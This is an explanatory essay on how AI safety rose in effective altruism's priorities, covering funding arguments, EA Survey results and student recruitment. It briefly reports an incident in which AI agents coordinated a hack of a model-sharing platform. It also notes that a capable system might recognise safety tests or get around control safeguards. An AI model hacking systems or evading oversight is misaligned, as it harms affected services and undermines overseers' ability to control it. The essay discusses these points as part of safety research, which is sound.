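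Alexander agreed that the argument Matthews had heard was of this kind. The better reply is that the serious case for AI safety doesn't use it. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* points out that MIRI, the charity Matthews used as an example, rejected such arguments itself, as Karnofsky had acknowledged in 2012. After getting to know staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, he found that they generally tried to show that the key scenarios had a probability of at least 1% or 10%. These might be bad estimates, but they are far larger than 10<sup>-65</sup>, which is smaller than the chance of winning seven lotteries with one ticket in each, at odds of one in 300 million per ticket. In the worked example, a reduction of 1 in 33,000 was enough even without counting future people.

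This reply deals with the argument with 10<sup>52</sup> people, but part of the worry remains. Even if $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points, someone who gives $5,000 has only about a one in two billion chance of preventing extinction. The same $5,000 would buy more than 800 bed nets, which will almost certainly protect somebody. A supporter of AI safety can answer that voting is similar, since votes together decide elections even though a single vote hardly ever does. A donor may accept that and still reasonably prefer to be fairly sure of having helped, and multiplying probabilities will not show that this preference about risk is mistaken.

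Members of the movement also objected to other parts of the article. *Effective altruism is a big tent* argues that Matthews had treated one camp as the whole movement. Giving What We Can and GiveWell still worked mainly on poverty, and just before the panel on AI the audience had heard from Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving to education, development and renewable energy. Jeff Kaufman also gave a talk at the conference arguing that poverty should come first. According to *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), he had expected to be on a panel, learned about two hours beforehand that he would be giving a talk instead, and skipped lunch to write it.

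*No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* replies to the joke about computer science majors. It states that the people who first worried about AI were more often mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers, and that many computer scientists were persuaded later. The author had been studying genetics and economics. This is a good answer to the idea that programmers invented the cause to flatter themselves, but it does not explain why the cause then became so popular among people who work in tech. Even if the argument for the cause may have appealed to some of them for bad reasons, it could still be correct.

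### Evidence without trials

The movement built its reputation on the kind of evidence that supports bed nets. Giving What We Can cites a review of randomised trials which found that nets prevented 5.53 deaths for every 1,000 children they protected for a year. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 29* describes how staff later check the predictions behind some of its grants. AI safety grants can't be checked this way. A catastrophe would leave nobody to evaluate them, and if none happened, evaluators couldn't tell whether a grant had prevented one or there had never been any danger.

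Karnofsky had made a similar objection to the Singularity Institute's plans in 2012. According to Open Philanthropy, he moderated his view after studying the history of philanthropy. His staff went through 100 claimed successes, and he found a surprising number of cases in which a donor had achieved something large mainly by thinking ahead. Even allowing for historians' tendency to remember successes and forget failures, he thought there were too many such cases to dismiss. He still believed that much of the effective altruism community gave too little weight to feedback.

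Historical examples show that planning without feedback sometimes works, but not how often, because nobody has a matching list of failures. As a substitute for feedback, Dewey suggested in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* tracking the growth of the field, while warning that growth might not be the right strategy. Counting researchers is like counting bed nets delivered without any data on malaria. A funder can confirm that the money arrived, but the number of researchers could double while the risk went up.

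Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) compared the evidence for AI safety with the evidence for two of the movement's other causes. Their article, *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, published in *Economy and Society*, drew on documents and more than 200 interviews from three research projects.

One of the other two causes was neglected tropical diseases, such as leprosy and schistosomiasis, an illness caused by parasitic worms. Effective altruists mostly paid for more of the existing treatments, but estimates of how well these worked still turned out to be unreliable. In 2012 Giving What We Can revised its estimate for deworming pills because the figures it had relied on contained significant errors and the pills were less effective than it had thought. One interviewee was tired of expensive trials that found "barely any difference".

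The other cause was cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells instead of slaughtering animals. Animal Charity Evaluators, a movement organisation that recommends animal charities, called its own cost-effectiveness estimate for one cultured meat group "too speculative". A second group, the Good Food Institute, thought competitive products might be about a decade away, but Animal Charity Evaluators thought 10 to 70 years was more realistic. Animal Charity Evaluators had nevertheless made the Good Food Institute one of its top charities in 2016.

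Taillandier and colleagues found that people justified spending on AI safety more by the size of the possible reward than by evidence that the work was tractable. A computer science student told them that he had resisted the arguments for a while because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. Population ethics, the study of how much future people count, changed his mind by convincing him that success would be worth more, though that isn't evidence that success is likely.

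Taillandier and colleagues also describe Open Philanthropy's decision as resting on "entrepreneurial intuition". That is partly fair. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that there were real questions about whether any useful work was possible yet, but that the cause was important and neglected enough to prioritise anyway. But his team also asked to speak to 35 AI researchers outside its own circle, seeking out sceptics in particular, and spoke to 25 of them. It met fewer strong critics than it had expected, although a few of the researchers it thought most likely to be sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

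Deworming, like AI safety, depended on judgement, but someone could find the mistake because the pills had measurable effects. Other researchers looked at the data, and the charity changed its estimate. An equally large mistake about AI safety could last for decades without anyone noticing.

### Could the work be useless or harmful?

Extra work on AI safety might achieve nothing even if the danger is real. Early research might soon be out of date, and Karnofsky also mentioned that well-funded AI companies might solve the problems themselves. They have a commercial reason to make their systems follow instructions, since they will lose customers if their products don't. The usual reply is that commercial incentives cover failures that customers notice, but are weaker for failures that appear only in much more powerful systems or that harm everyone else. A company racing its competitors may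 also not take the time to look for such failures.

This justifies some outside work, but not all of it. A donation's benefit comes only from research that would not have happened without it. If companies would have done 90% of the research just as soon anyway, the donation accounts for only a tenth of the benefit, and the cost per life in the table rises tenfold.

The expected benefit falls further if the work might do harm, because harm has to be subtracted. Suppose there is a 60% chance that $1 billion lowers extinction risk by 0.02 points and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.012 − 0.008 = 0.004 points, slightly better than the break-even of 0.003. If the chances are 55% and 45% instead, the expected reduction is 0.002 points, which is below break-even. A small shift in confidence about whether the work helps or hurts can therefore reverse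 the ranking, even when the possible effects stay the same size.

The harm Karnofsky had in mind in 2016 was mostly bad publicity. He worried that exaggerated media stories might lead to premature regulation, which might drive research abroad or turn AI researchers against the subject. His answer was to consult researchers widely, avoid alarmism and also talk about the benefits of AI. His list of main reservations did not include the fear that safety work would speed AI up. One reason he gave for opposing early regulation was that it might slow AI down, since he thought the systems of the time did a lot of good and posed few risks.

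Others had already asked whether efforts to make AI safer might also speed up its development. Safety research that makes a system follow instructions also makes it easier to sell. Warnings that AI will be the most powerful technology in history may attract people who want to own it. Funders may also support a developer in the hope of making it more careful. Taillandier and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit and later released ChatGPT. Amodei and Olah, two of the three friends who had advised Karnofsky on timing, later co-founded Anthropic, now a leading AI company.

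Supporters reply that the money and talent would have come to AI anyway. By 2016 Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million and OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion, as Karnofsky noted at the time, while safety grants were tiny. They argue that if advanced AI was going to arrive regardless, it was better to have people at the leading companies who took the dangers seriously. This reply is convincing for an academic grant to study how systems fail, but much less so for helping to start or fund a company that competes at the frontier, because such a company pushes its rivals to move faster. That effect might outweigh everything else the movement did on AI, but its size remains a matter of opinion because nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without the movement.

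### What AI progress has changed by late 2026

The timing premise is much easier to defend now than it was then. Karnofsky's 20-year period runs until 2036, and AI has not yet caused a second industrial revolution. But AI agents can now do substantial software projects with little help, and Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that many experts think transformative AI could arrive within the next few years. Matthews, who now works at Coefficient Giving, has since written that he was wrong not to take the technology seriously in 2015.

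In the worked example, raising the chance of arrival from 10% to 80% raises the total risk from 0.5% to 4%. $1 billion would then have to remove only about one part in 1,300 of the risk to break even with GiveWell, instead of one part in 170. But people who were right about timing could still be wrong about extinction, and the 5% in that calculation is still invented. One new piece of evidence about the danger is an incident Coefficient Giving mentions, in which AI agents from OpenAI coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. This makes it harder to dismiss the idea that agents could do serious damage, though it is a long way from human extinction.

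AI safety has also become less neglected, which weakens the case for it. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, as much as the whole sum in the example. Under the movement's own test, a field with 100 times as much money needs a donation 100 times as large to grow by 1%. The chance of transformative AI can rise at most tenfold from 10%, so a large enough increase in funding can cancel the whole gain from the timing premise. Safety work may still be neglected compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable. Coefficient Giving also says that it has more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, an extra skilled researcher may be worth more, relative to an extra dollar, than in 2016.

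Progress in AI has not settled whether safety work lowers the risk, but it has made some of the research more practical. Researchers can now study AI agents that misbehave, whereas Karnofsky had to reason from a system that played Atari games. Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient Giving funds, works on control, which means safeguards against a system with the wrong goals. Researchers can test these safeguards on today's models, but a much more capable system might recognise the tests or find a way around the safeguards that nobody had thought of. Faster progress leaves less time to find out whether the safeguards would hold against such a system.

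## How AI rose in members' priorities, 2015 to 2024

Karnofsky and a few colleagues decided to make AI a priority at Open Philanthropy, and the wider membership came to prioritize it more slowly. In 2015, respondents to the EA Survey rated global poverty well above every other cause. By 2024, respondents rated AI risk and global health about equally. Average ratings can change because members change their minds or because different people answer the survey, and much of the dispute over AI's place in the movement is about which happened.

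### How the survey works

According to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Survey* entry, the survey began in 2014 as a project of Rethink Charity, and Rethink Priorities now runs it. Anyone can take part. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* invited everyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or was engaged with the community, "however loosely". The organisers shared the link through online forums, social media, local groups and the movement's organisations, according to *2024 version of the EA survey*.

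No complete list of members exists, so surveys cannot sample them at random. *EA Survey 2019 Series* warns that respondents are disproportionately people who subscribe to the movement's media. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 40% of engaged members had filled in the 2019 survey (Todd 2020, *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community*). The share was presumably smaller among people with looser ties. Since involved members favour AI more than others do, the overall figures probably overstate support for AI among everyone connected with the movement.

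Respondents rate each cause on a five-point scale. The lowest rating means the cause should get no resources, the middle one that it deserves significant resources, and the highest that it should be the top priority. Respondents can give the highest rating to several causes, and in 2019 about one in six of those who used that rating gave it to more than one. So when 35% of respondents call AI a top priority, some of them may have given malaria the same rating.

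The 2019 survey results that Rethink Charity published can be used to argue that members still cared most about poverty or that they no longer did, depending on which question is quoted. When people rated each cause, global poverty got the most top ratings, followed by climate change and then AI. When the same people had to choose one of five broad categories, 41% chose the long-term future, more than chose global poverty. Among those who had called AI a top priority, 85% chose the long-term future, as did 46% of those who had said the same of climate change.

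### Ratings from 2015 to 2024

Between 2015 and 2020 the ratings of most causes rose, while global poverty's slowly fell. In 2020 poverty was still clearly first, and AI shared second place with research into how to choose causes. By 2022 poverty, AI and biosecurity (preventing natural or deliberate pandemics) were so close that a randomly chosen respondent was about equally likely to rate any one of them above or below another. After that, only the ratings of AI and animal welfare rose, and animal welfare joined the leading group for the first time in 2024.

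About 1,850 people rated causes in 2024. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, summarises the results for Rethink Priorities:

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

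Many respondents support biosecurity, but few are enthusiastic about it. Animal welfare has more enthusiasts, but also more people who think it should be a low priority. Respondents are more divided over climate change, with 35% putting it at or near the top and 38% saying they would give it few or no resources. For each cause, at least half of respondents wanted to give it significant resources, so AI has risen without displacing the other causes.

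These are the latest ratings. Moss, who leads the survey team at Rethink Priorities, and his colleagues published them in December 2025.

Most of the rise in AI's rating came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. The rating had been climbing since 2015, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when the 2022 survey was already under way. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine may have raised the ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security. Money may also have played a part, since the movement's funds grew until about 2021 and then shrank with the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a large donor to the movement. The effects of these influences can't be separated using the survey.

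### The engagement gap

Respondents also rate their engagement with the movement from 1 to 5. Someone at level 3 might subscribe to the 80,000 Hours podcast or go to a local group. Level 4 includes attending an EA Global conference or organising a meetup. Level 5 means heavy involvement, "perhaps helping to lead an EA group or working at an EA-aligned organization". Analysts usually count levels 4 and 5 as high engagement and the rest as low. The ratings are self-reported, but *EA Survey 2020* reports that they fit well with which groups people belong to and what they do in them.

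Engagement predicts people's views of the causes better than anything else in the data. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, looked at which causes each respondent rated highest in 2022. They counted AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks as longtermist, global poverty and mental health as near-term, and animal welfare as neither. In 2024 Rethink Priorities instead asked what percentage of the movement's resources each broad group of causes should get.

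| | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: highest rating only to longtermist causes | 47% | 26% |
| 2022: highest rating only to near-term causes | 13% | 31% |
| 2024: average share for longtermist causes | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| 2024: average share for near-term work on people | 29.6% | 45.8% |

In the 2022 rows, the remaining 40% or so of each group gave their highest rating to causes of both kinds or of neither.

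The gap looks smaller when people divide up resources than when they name favourites. In 2024 highly engaged respondents gave animals 26.1%, so even they wanted more for people and animals alive now or soon, combined, than for longtermist causes. Committed members do not want to spend everything on AI, though a newcomer might think so from the talk at a conference. Across all respondents, the averages were 35.0% for longtermist causes, 36.6% for near-term work on people, 24.3% for animals and 10.0% for everything else. These add up to about 106%, so they are not exact shares of one budget.

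Some members object to the labels. JWS, a commenter on the 2022 results, pointed out that somebody can work on AI or nuclear war for the sake of people alive today, and worried that sorting causes into two camps would deepen the division. Moss replied that people who support one longtermist cause tend to support the others, whatever their reasons, and that he would welcome better names. The objection has some force for AI in particular, because many members now expect dangerous systems within years. Still, in 2024 people who rated AI highly gave almost twice as much to the longtermist category as people who did not, so most of them seem not to have considered AI a near-term cause.

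The rise of AI doesn't simply reflect a growing share of highly engaged people in the sample. That share rose from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022, but at the 2022 rates in the table, an 11-point increase would raise the share favouring only longtermist causes by about 2 points. Support for AI also grew among both highly engaged and less engaged people over those years.

Age and gender matter less than engagement. In 2022, after Jamie E and Moss controlled for other factors, men and younger people leaned more towards longtermist causes, as did white respondents slightly. In 2024 men allocated marginally more resources to longtermist causes, and women and non-binary people rated climate change and mental health higher, but age no longer made much difference to how people divided resources. Among highly engaged respondents in 2020, men and others supported longtermist causes, which include AI safety,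 about equally, but the others supported near-term causes more than men did.

One reader of the 2022 results, huw, wondered whether people who have lived further from suffering find it easier to care about the distant future, but the survey didn't test this.

### AE Studio's contrary result

A 2024 survey by AE Studio, an organisation that works on AI alignment, seemed to contradict the evidence that more engaged members are more supportive of AI as a cause. AE Studio surveyed about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes. It recruited them through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and promised to donate $40 for each eligible response. Asked how promising they found each cause, respondents rated AI and existential risk below global health and animal welfare. About a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, and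 about 45% disagreed.

Rethink Priorities replied that its sample contained more active members than AE Studio's, and that these members showed the opposite pattern. In 2022 more than 500 respondents worked for an effective altruism organisation and more than 800 did direct work on a cause, and both groups rated AI and biosecurity highest. Rethink Priorities suspected that the word "promising" had caused the discrepancy. A respondent can call every cause promising, and the word may suggest a young field with room to grow, though that hardly describes global health. People who favour longtermist causes may also dislike the phrase "primary focus" because they want the movement to stay open to others.

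AE Studio replied that the two teams got different answers because they had asked different questions, but it agreed that Rethink Priorities' ratings were the better guide to action because they came from a larger sample and were about resources. That seems right, since a question about how to divide resources is closer to what people mean by a priority, and 250 volunteers from two websites are weak evidence against several waves of a much larger survey. Both teams agreed that a significant minority of members think the movement has gone too far towards AI.

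AE Studio also asked its respondents to guess what the others would say, which the EA Survey does not do. They correctly expected AI to be popular, but they guessed it would average 4.43 out of 5 and it averaged 3.84. They also wrongly expected it to score higher than poverty and animal welfare. If people who work on these causes every week overestimate one another's enthusiasm for AI, newcomers may well do the same.

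### Ideas that go with support for AI

Since 2022 respondents have also said whether they agree with some general statements. Four of these go together:

- Effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good (46% agreed in 2022 and 37% disagreed).
- I am comfortable supporting work with a low probability of success and a high impact (66% and 19%).
- I endorse being roughly risk-neutral, even if that makes it more likely that I have no impact at all (37% and 41%).
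- Most of the expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings (27% and 43%).

Jamie E and Moss averaged each person's agreement with the four ideas and compared it with how much higher that person rated longtermist causes than near-term ones. The correlation was .55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The four ideas therefore account for about 30% of the variation in preferences between the two groups of causes, which is a lot for a few survey questions.

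The ideas correlate much more strongly with support for AI safety than with support for biosecurity or nuclear security. This is probably because pandemics have happened and nuclear weapons have been used, so someone can worry about them without putting much weight on speculative arguments. People who rated AI safety highly in 2024 were also less likely to think the movement should defer to mainstream experts. Karnofsky, by contrast, changed his mind partly because of how established AI researchers reacted.

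Agreeing that the long-term future matters most only partly explains members' preferences. The statement about low probabilities predicted them about equally well, and Moss thinks members differ more over what counts as good evidence than over the value of future people. The case for prioritizing AI safety can succeed without counting future people, and a member who accepts longtermism may still reject AI safety because nobody can measure whether it works.

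AI kept rising in members' priorities between 2022 and 2024, but average agreement with each of these philosophical ideas barely changed, so the ideas do not explain the rise. Agreement with longtermism even fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Members may instead have come to think that dangerous AI was nearer or more likely.

### Why engaged members favour AI

There are four main explanations of the engagement gap. Members may come to favour AI as they learn more; members who doubt the case for AI may drift away; jobs and grants in AI may draw its supporters further into the movement; or members may adopt the views of the movement's leaders. A survey taken at one moment can hardly distinguish between these explanations. For example, in a group of 100 newcomers, 40 might favour AI and 60 poverty relief. If 10 of the 60 switch to AI, the group ends up evenly split, at 50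 each. If 20 of the 60 leave instead, it also ends up evenly split, at 40 each.

#### Members change their minds

The best evidence that members were persuaded comes from people who took the survey twice. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, used scrambled email addresses to match 184 people across the 2015 and 2017 surveys. Of these, 36 raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 lowered it from there, while 9 raised poverty to that level and 17 lowered it. Because the comparison follows the same people, departures from the movement cannot explain the change.

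The sample is small, though. More than 1,900 people answered in 2015, so the match covers fewer than one in ten of them, and only those still interested enough to fill in the form again. The changes were also less dramatic than AI's net gain of 29 suggests, because 13 people who called AI the top priority in 2015 no longer did in 2017, while 24 moved the other way.

The 2019 survey has a larger sample, 1,944 people, but relies on respondents' memory. Among the 42% who said they had changed cause since joining, 54% now favoured the long-term future. Rethink Charity found that 57% of the changes it had details on were away from global poverty. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because if most people favour global poverty when they join, most changes will be away from it. Highly engaged people were more likely to have changed cause.

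Stronger evidence is that 55% of people who chose the long-term future in 2019 had changed cause since they joined, compared with 16% of those who chose global poverty. Some will have only moved from one existential risk to another. But by their own account, most longtermists did not hold that view when they joined, so the loss of other members does not fully explain why the movement became more longtermist.

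Even so, people can switch causes without changing their minds. Michelle Hutchinson, commenting on Todd's post, wrote that she had cared about the long-run future since about 2009 but did not know how to act on it until much later. Denise Melchin, by contrast, said that she might have looked like a convert from the outside, but had remained fairly agnostic and had put the community's preferences ahead of her own.

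#### Doubters leave

Melchin also suspected that people who reject longtermism stop calling themselves engaged, or effective altruists at all, while giving and working as before. The surveys would then show a change in the movement's views when only its membership had changed. Michael Plant, another commenter, thought, from what he had seen, that more people had dropped out this way than had converted to longtermism. Jonas Vollmer knew many more people who had converted than had left. People who leave are easy to lose touch with, so insiders probably undercount them.

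In 2019, disagreement over causes was the second most common reason people gave for having lost interest over the previous year. In later surveys, people who supported longtermism more tended to be more satisfied with the community. Rethink Priorities found in 2020 that, among the most engaged members, those who had joined earlier were noticeably less keen on near-term causes than recent arrivals. This could be because earlier members who favoured near-term causes had left, or because they had been persuaded to change their priorities. Moss thought it odd that departures would show up only among the most engaged.

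The first cohorts may also have been different from the start. In 2017, people who had found the movement by 2013 gave poverty less priority than newer members did. This suggests that members changed their priorities over time, but part of the difference may come from a new wave of recruits who cared about poverty, because Hurford and Barnett found the reverse in the 2015 survey, with newcomers giving poverty less priority than veterans did.

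#### Jobs and grants select

The upper levels of the engagement scale mention conferences, organising and working for the movement, so a dentist who gives 10% of their income to malaria charities for twenty years may never get above level 3. A commenter, Grayden, argued that the scale therefore classes supporters of global health as less engaged even when they are just as committed. In 2024, 42% of highly engaged respondents did good mainly by working full time on a cause, compared with 12% of the less engaged. Giving money was the main way for 17% of the highly engaged and 38% of the less engaged. If most of the movement's own jobs are in AI, high engagement will correlate with support for AI safety even if nobody changes their mind.

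This must account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Respondents who have signed the Giving What We Can pledge also tend to prefer longtermist causes, and anyone with an income can sign it, wherever they work. Todd found the same preference among users of the EA Forum, who need no job or invitation. When Rethink Charity held other factors constant in the 2019 data, LessWrong members were about 20 percentage points more likely than others to choose the long-term future. The forums select people too, since someone with no interest in AI may tire of reading about it. All of these factors together explained only about 15% of the variation in people's choices, so group membership is a poor guide to what someone thinks.

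#### People follow the leaders

Members might also favour AI because prominent people do. When Devon Fritz suggested that funding had tilted the community towards longtermism, Moss guessed that a lot of the influence came from the support of its elites, which was partly separate from the money. He had no data on this, and the survey has never asked anyone how far they rely on leaders' judgement about causes. (It does ask about deferring to mainstream experts, which is nearly the opposite.)

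In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism asked invitees to its Leaders Forum how they would divide the movement's resources. On average they gave 54% to longtermist causes, including about 30% of the total for AI alone, 24% to near-term causes, 20% to "meta" work such as movement building, and 2% to anything else. Todd compared this with the answers of roughly 450 people at engagement level 5 in that year's EA Survey, of whom 48% named a longtermist cause as their top cause, 24% a near-term one and 28% meta work. At level 3 the two most popular causes were global poverty and climate change. Todd concluded that the leaders represented the movement's core fairly well, and that the real divide was between the core and people who were new or only moderately involved.

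He was comparing an ideal budget with people's favourite causes, but somebody who thinks AI is the best cause may still want to give it only a third of the money. A supplementary survey allows a fairer comparison, though it came four years later. In the winter of 2023 to 2024, about 600 members divided up the movement's resources themselves, giving 23% to AI, 16% to other existential risks, 30% to global health and development and 19% to farmed animals. Jamie E and Moss found that the leaders had wanted more than this for AI and existential risk, and less for both global health and farmed animals. Highly engaged members favoured AI somewhat more than other members did, but ranked the causes in the same order.

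The figures for leaders also come from a narrow group. *EA Leaders Forum* (Gertler, 2019) lists six respondents from Open Philanthropy, four from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and nobody from GiveWell. In the discussion below the post, the Centre's staff explained that they had invited people who shaped the movement's overall direction. They admitted that the event leaned towards longtermism, said they would not give much weight to the figures on causes, and thought that the event's name might need to change. Later figures for leaders have an even narrower base: Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* had 25 respondents from that forum.

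Plant thought Todd was too pleased that the core agreed with the leaders. If they agreed because people who disagreed had left, Plant argued, that was nothing to celebrate. Todd accepted that departures might explain part of the agreement, and that the leaders might have caused the shift, but he thought decisions about the future should start from the community as it was. That is a sensible basis for planning the next conference, but the agreement of the most engaged members is poor evidence that the priorities are right. All four explanations would produce such agreement, and only the first has anything to do with the merits of AI safety.

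#### What following the same people would show

To tell the four explanations apart, researchers would have to interview the same group of newcomers every year, including those who lose interest. If persuasion is the main cause, individuals should rate AI higher as they learn more, whether or not they get a job in the movement. If doubters leave, people who favour poverty relief should keep their views but become less engaged. If jobs keep supporters of AI involved, those who are hired should become more engaged than equally keen applicants who are turned down. Deference is the hardest to detect. The evidence for it would be people changing their ratings after a leading organisation makes an announcement, without being able to explain the argument behind it.

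A partial version of this already exists. Rethink Priorities matched respondents across the 2022 and 2024 surveys to study their politics, and the same match could show who changed their ratings of AI. But it found only about 730 of the roughly 3,200 people from 2022 in the later survey. The rest may have left the movement, skipped the survey or used a different email address, and they include the people whose answers would matter most.

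## What draws newcomers to AI safety, 2014 to 2024

In 2019, more than half of the members who put the long-term future first said they had favoured something else when they joined. They may have come to effective altruism for quite different reasons from those that later turned them towards AI. The surveys have plenty on how people find the movement but very little on why they then take up AI safety, so evidence on that has to come more from what students and organisers have written about themselves.

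### Where people first hear of the movement

When .impact and Charity Science, two effective altruist organisations, ran the movement's first survey in May 2014, 39.1% of respondents said they had first heard of effective altruism on LessWrong. By 2019 that share had fallen to 9.6%, level with 80,000 Hours, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*. In 2024 LessWrong's share was still below 10%, while that of 80,000 Hours had risen to 15.8%. Only personal contacts introduced more people, at 17.9%, though their share had fallen from 22.6% in *EA Survey 2022*. Among the people who had become involved most recently, 24.6% had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours.

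Respondents also tick everything that was important for getting them involved. About 20% ticked 80,000 Hours in 2014 and 2015, compared with 59.2% in 2024, when 45% ticked personal contacts and 34.2% ticked GiveWell.

80,000 Hours promotes the survey to its own audience, which could inflate these figures. In 2024, 18.5% of respondents came to the survey that way. Without them, 80,000 Hours falls from second to third as a source of first contact, with 11.5%. 53.2% of the remaining respondents call it important, which is still a higher share than for anything else. Excluding this group probably overcorrects, because the people 80,000 Hours did recruit are the most likely to read its newsletter.

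AI's rating as a cause rose while LessWrong's share of newcomers shrank. This is evidence against the idea that AI became a priority in the movement because rationalists joined in large numbers. LessWrong members were much more likely than others to put the long-term future first in 2019, so if newcomers' priorities depended only on where they came from, AI's rating should have fallen.

80,000 Hours looks like a better candidate, because it had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. But in the 2022 survey, 28.6% of the people it had introduced to effective altruism gave global poverty the top rating, compared with 28.7% of all respondents. Among people who had joined in 2021 or later, its recruits were slightly more likely than average to give poverty the top rating (34.2% against 33.2%) and a little less keen on animal welfare. Someone can rate both poverty and AI highly, so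 80,000 Hours may still have attracted supporters of AI safety, but its recruits were not generally indifferent to poverty, at least before it narrowed its focus in 2025.

About half of the people who came through 80,000 Hours found it without active promotion, for instance by searching the web for "ethical career". Someone who searches for that wants a useful job and may not have chosen a problem to work on yet. 80,000 Hours then shows them a ranking of problems with AI at the top.

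Books mostly introduce people to effective altruism through subjects other than AI safety. In 2024, of those who had come through a book, article or blog post and gave details, 34.7% mentioned Singer, 18.9% MacAskill and only 3.7% Yudkowsky. The two most common books were MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* and Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, which are mainly about giving and global poverty. This fits Hurford and Barnett's 2017 finding that newcomers favoured poverty as a cause more than veterans did.

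What people call important also depends on how involved they have become:

| Important for getting involved (2024) | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| Personal contact with members | 60.9% | 26.5% |
| A local or university group | 40.5% | 19% |
| EA Global conferences | 24.9% | 3.3% |
| GiveWell | 30.9% | 38.2% |
| Astral Codex Ten (Scott Alexander's blog) | 20.6% | about 31% |

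This is partly circular, because the engagement scale itself includes going to conferences and helping to run groups. Still, the less engaged mostly read things, while the highly engaged have usually met people as well.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people who were doing longtermist work or were interested in it, chosen mostly because its staff or advisers expected their careers to do a lot of good. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that they gave roughly 40% of the credit for the largest influences on them to organisations, 30% to conversations with particular people, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to groups and discussion sites. University groups received most of the credit that went to groups, and four of them, at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, received 40 to 55% of it. On average, respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related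 ideas at age 20.

Rose warns that these are mainly success stories. A student who went to one Stanford meeting and disliked it would not have received a survey invitation. The figures can therefore show which influences successful recruits remember, but not what proportion of students each influence won over or put off.

### Did people come for the ideas or for a cause?

In the winter of 2023 to 2024, Rethink Priorities asked members of the movement what had got them involved. Jamie E and Moss report that most said the movement's philosophical ideas and principles had mattered more to them than its specific causes. When asked whether they would still have joined if the community had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time, 57.2% thought they probably would have, and 31.5% thought they probably would not.

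These answers are compatible, because someone may love the idea of comparing ways to do good and still leave a group that never discusses animals.

The 31.5% covers people who joined for any cause, because the question asked about whatever causes each person had cared about at the time and did not mention AI. Someone who came for malaria nets and someone who came to prevent an AI catastrophe would give the same answer. If a fifth of the 31.5% came for AI, then about 6% of respondents joined because of it, and if half did, about 16% joined because of it. The survey provides no basis for choosing between these figures. In the 2019 data, Rethink Priorities found that most of those who had changed cause had moved away from global poverty, so poverty was probably the reason for many of the 31.5%.

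Even a question that named AI would miss people who were drawn to AI safety after joining, such as a member who joined out of concern about poverty and switched to AI three years later. Respondents are also guessing what they might have decided years ago in a hypothetical version of the movement.

### One student's way through a university group

The most detailed account of how a student comes to prioritise AI safety is by Banerjee (2023), who regretted prioritising it. *University EA Groups Need Fixing* explains why he resigned as president of the effective altruism group at Columbia University and left the community. He admitted that the post was more aggressive than he had first intended.

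As a first-year student, Banerjee heard a rumour that the group was a cult, which intrigued him. A friend was taking its introductory course, the Arete Fellowship, and came back each week with something interesting. Banerjee took the course the following spring and loved it. When he asked how to get more involved, the organisers told him about an EA Global conference in San Francisco and a retreat for people building longtermist groups. He flew out to both three months after joining.

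He enjoyed the conference, where he had about thirty one-to-one conversations. He felt lost at the retreat, where people kept discussing ideas he had never heard of. He nodded and occasionally said "that makes sense". Almost everyone told him AI safety was the most important cause. He knew he should not change his mind too much after any single conversation, but he went home calling himself a longtermist who prioritised AI safety. Several months later, he reread some criticisms of the movement and decided he had been too easily convinced.

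By then he was president, a role that paid what he called "an outrageous amount of money", though he did not say how much. At the time, Open Philanthropy's fellowship for student organisers offered American undergraduates between $45,000 and $80,000 a year for full-time work, and part-timers a proportion of that. Most worked 15 hours a week or less. Assuming a full-time year of 2,000 hours, the pay was between $22.50 and $40 an hour. A former Haverford College student commented that campus jobs there paid $9 to $10 an hour.

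#### Why he thought AI safety grips undergraduates

Banerjee's explanation starts with the order of the course. The first three weeks covered the good a person can do, the large differences between charities, and empathy with animals. The next three covered existential risk, longtermism and AI. Students spent the seventh week on their own opinions and the eighth on what to do next. He thought the students who stayed were mostly those convinced by the weeks on risk and the future, because the facilitator was passionate about those topics, the students were already interested in technology, or they felt social or emotional pressure. Those who preferred the opening weeks might conclude that the group had no place for them. As this happened each year, the group would become more uniform.

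Banerjee gave an example from a course he had led. In its final week, he asked five participants to name the most pressing problem. Global health and AI safety got two votes each, and climate change got one. The two who chose AI safety had no background in AI, which he took as a sign that something had probably gone wrong.

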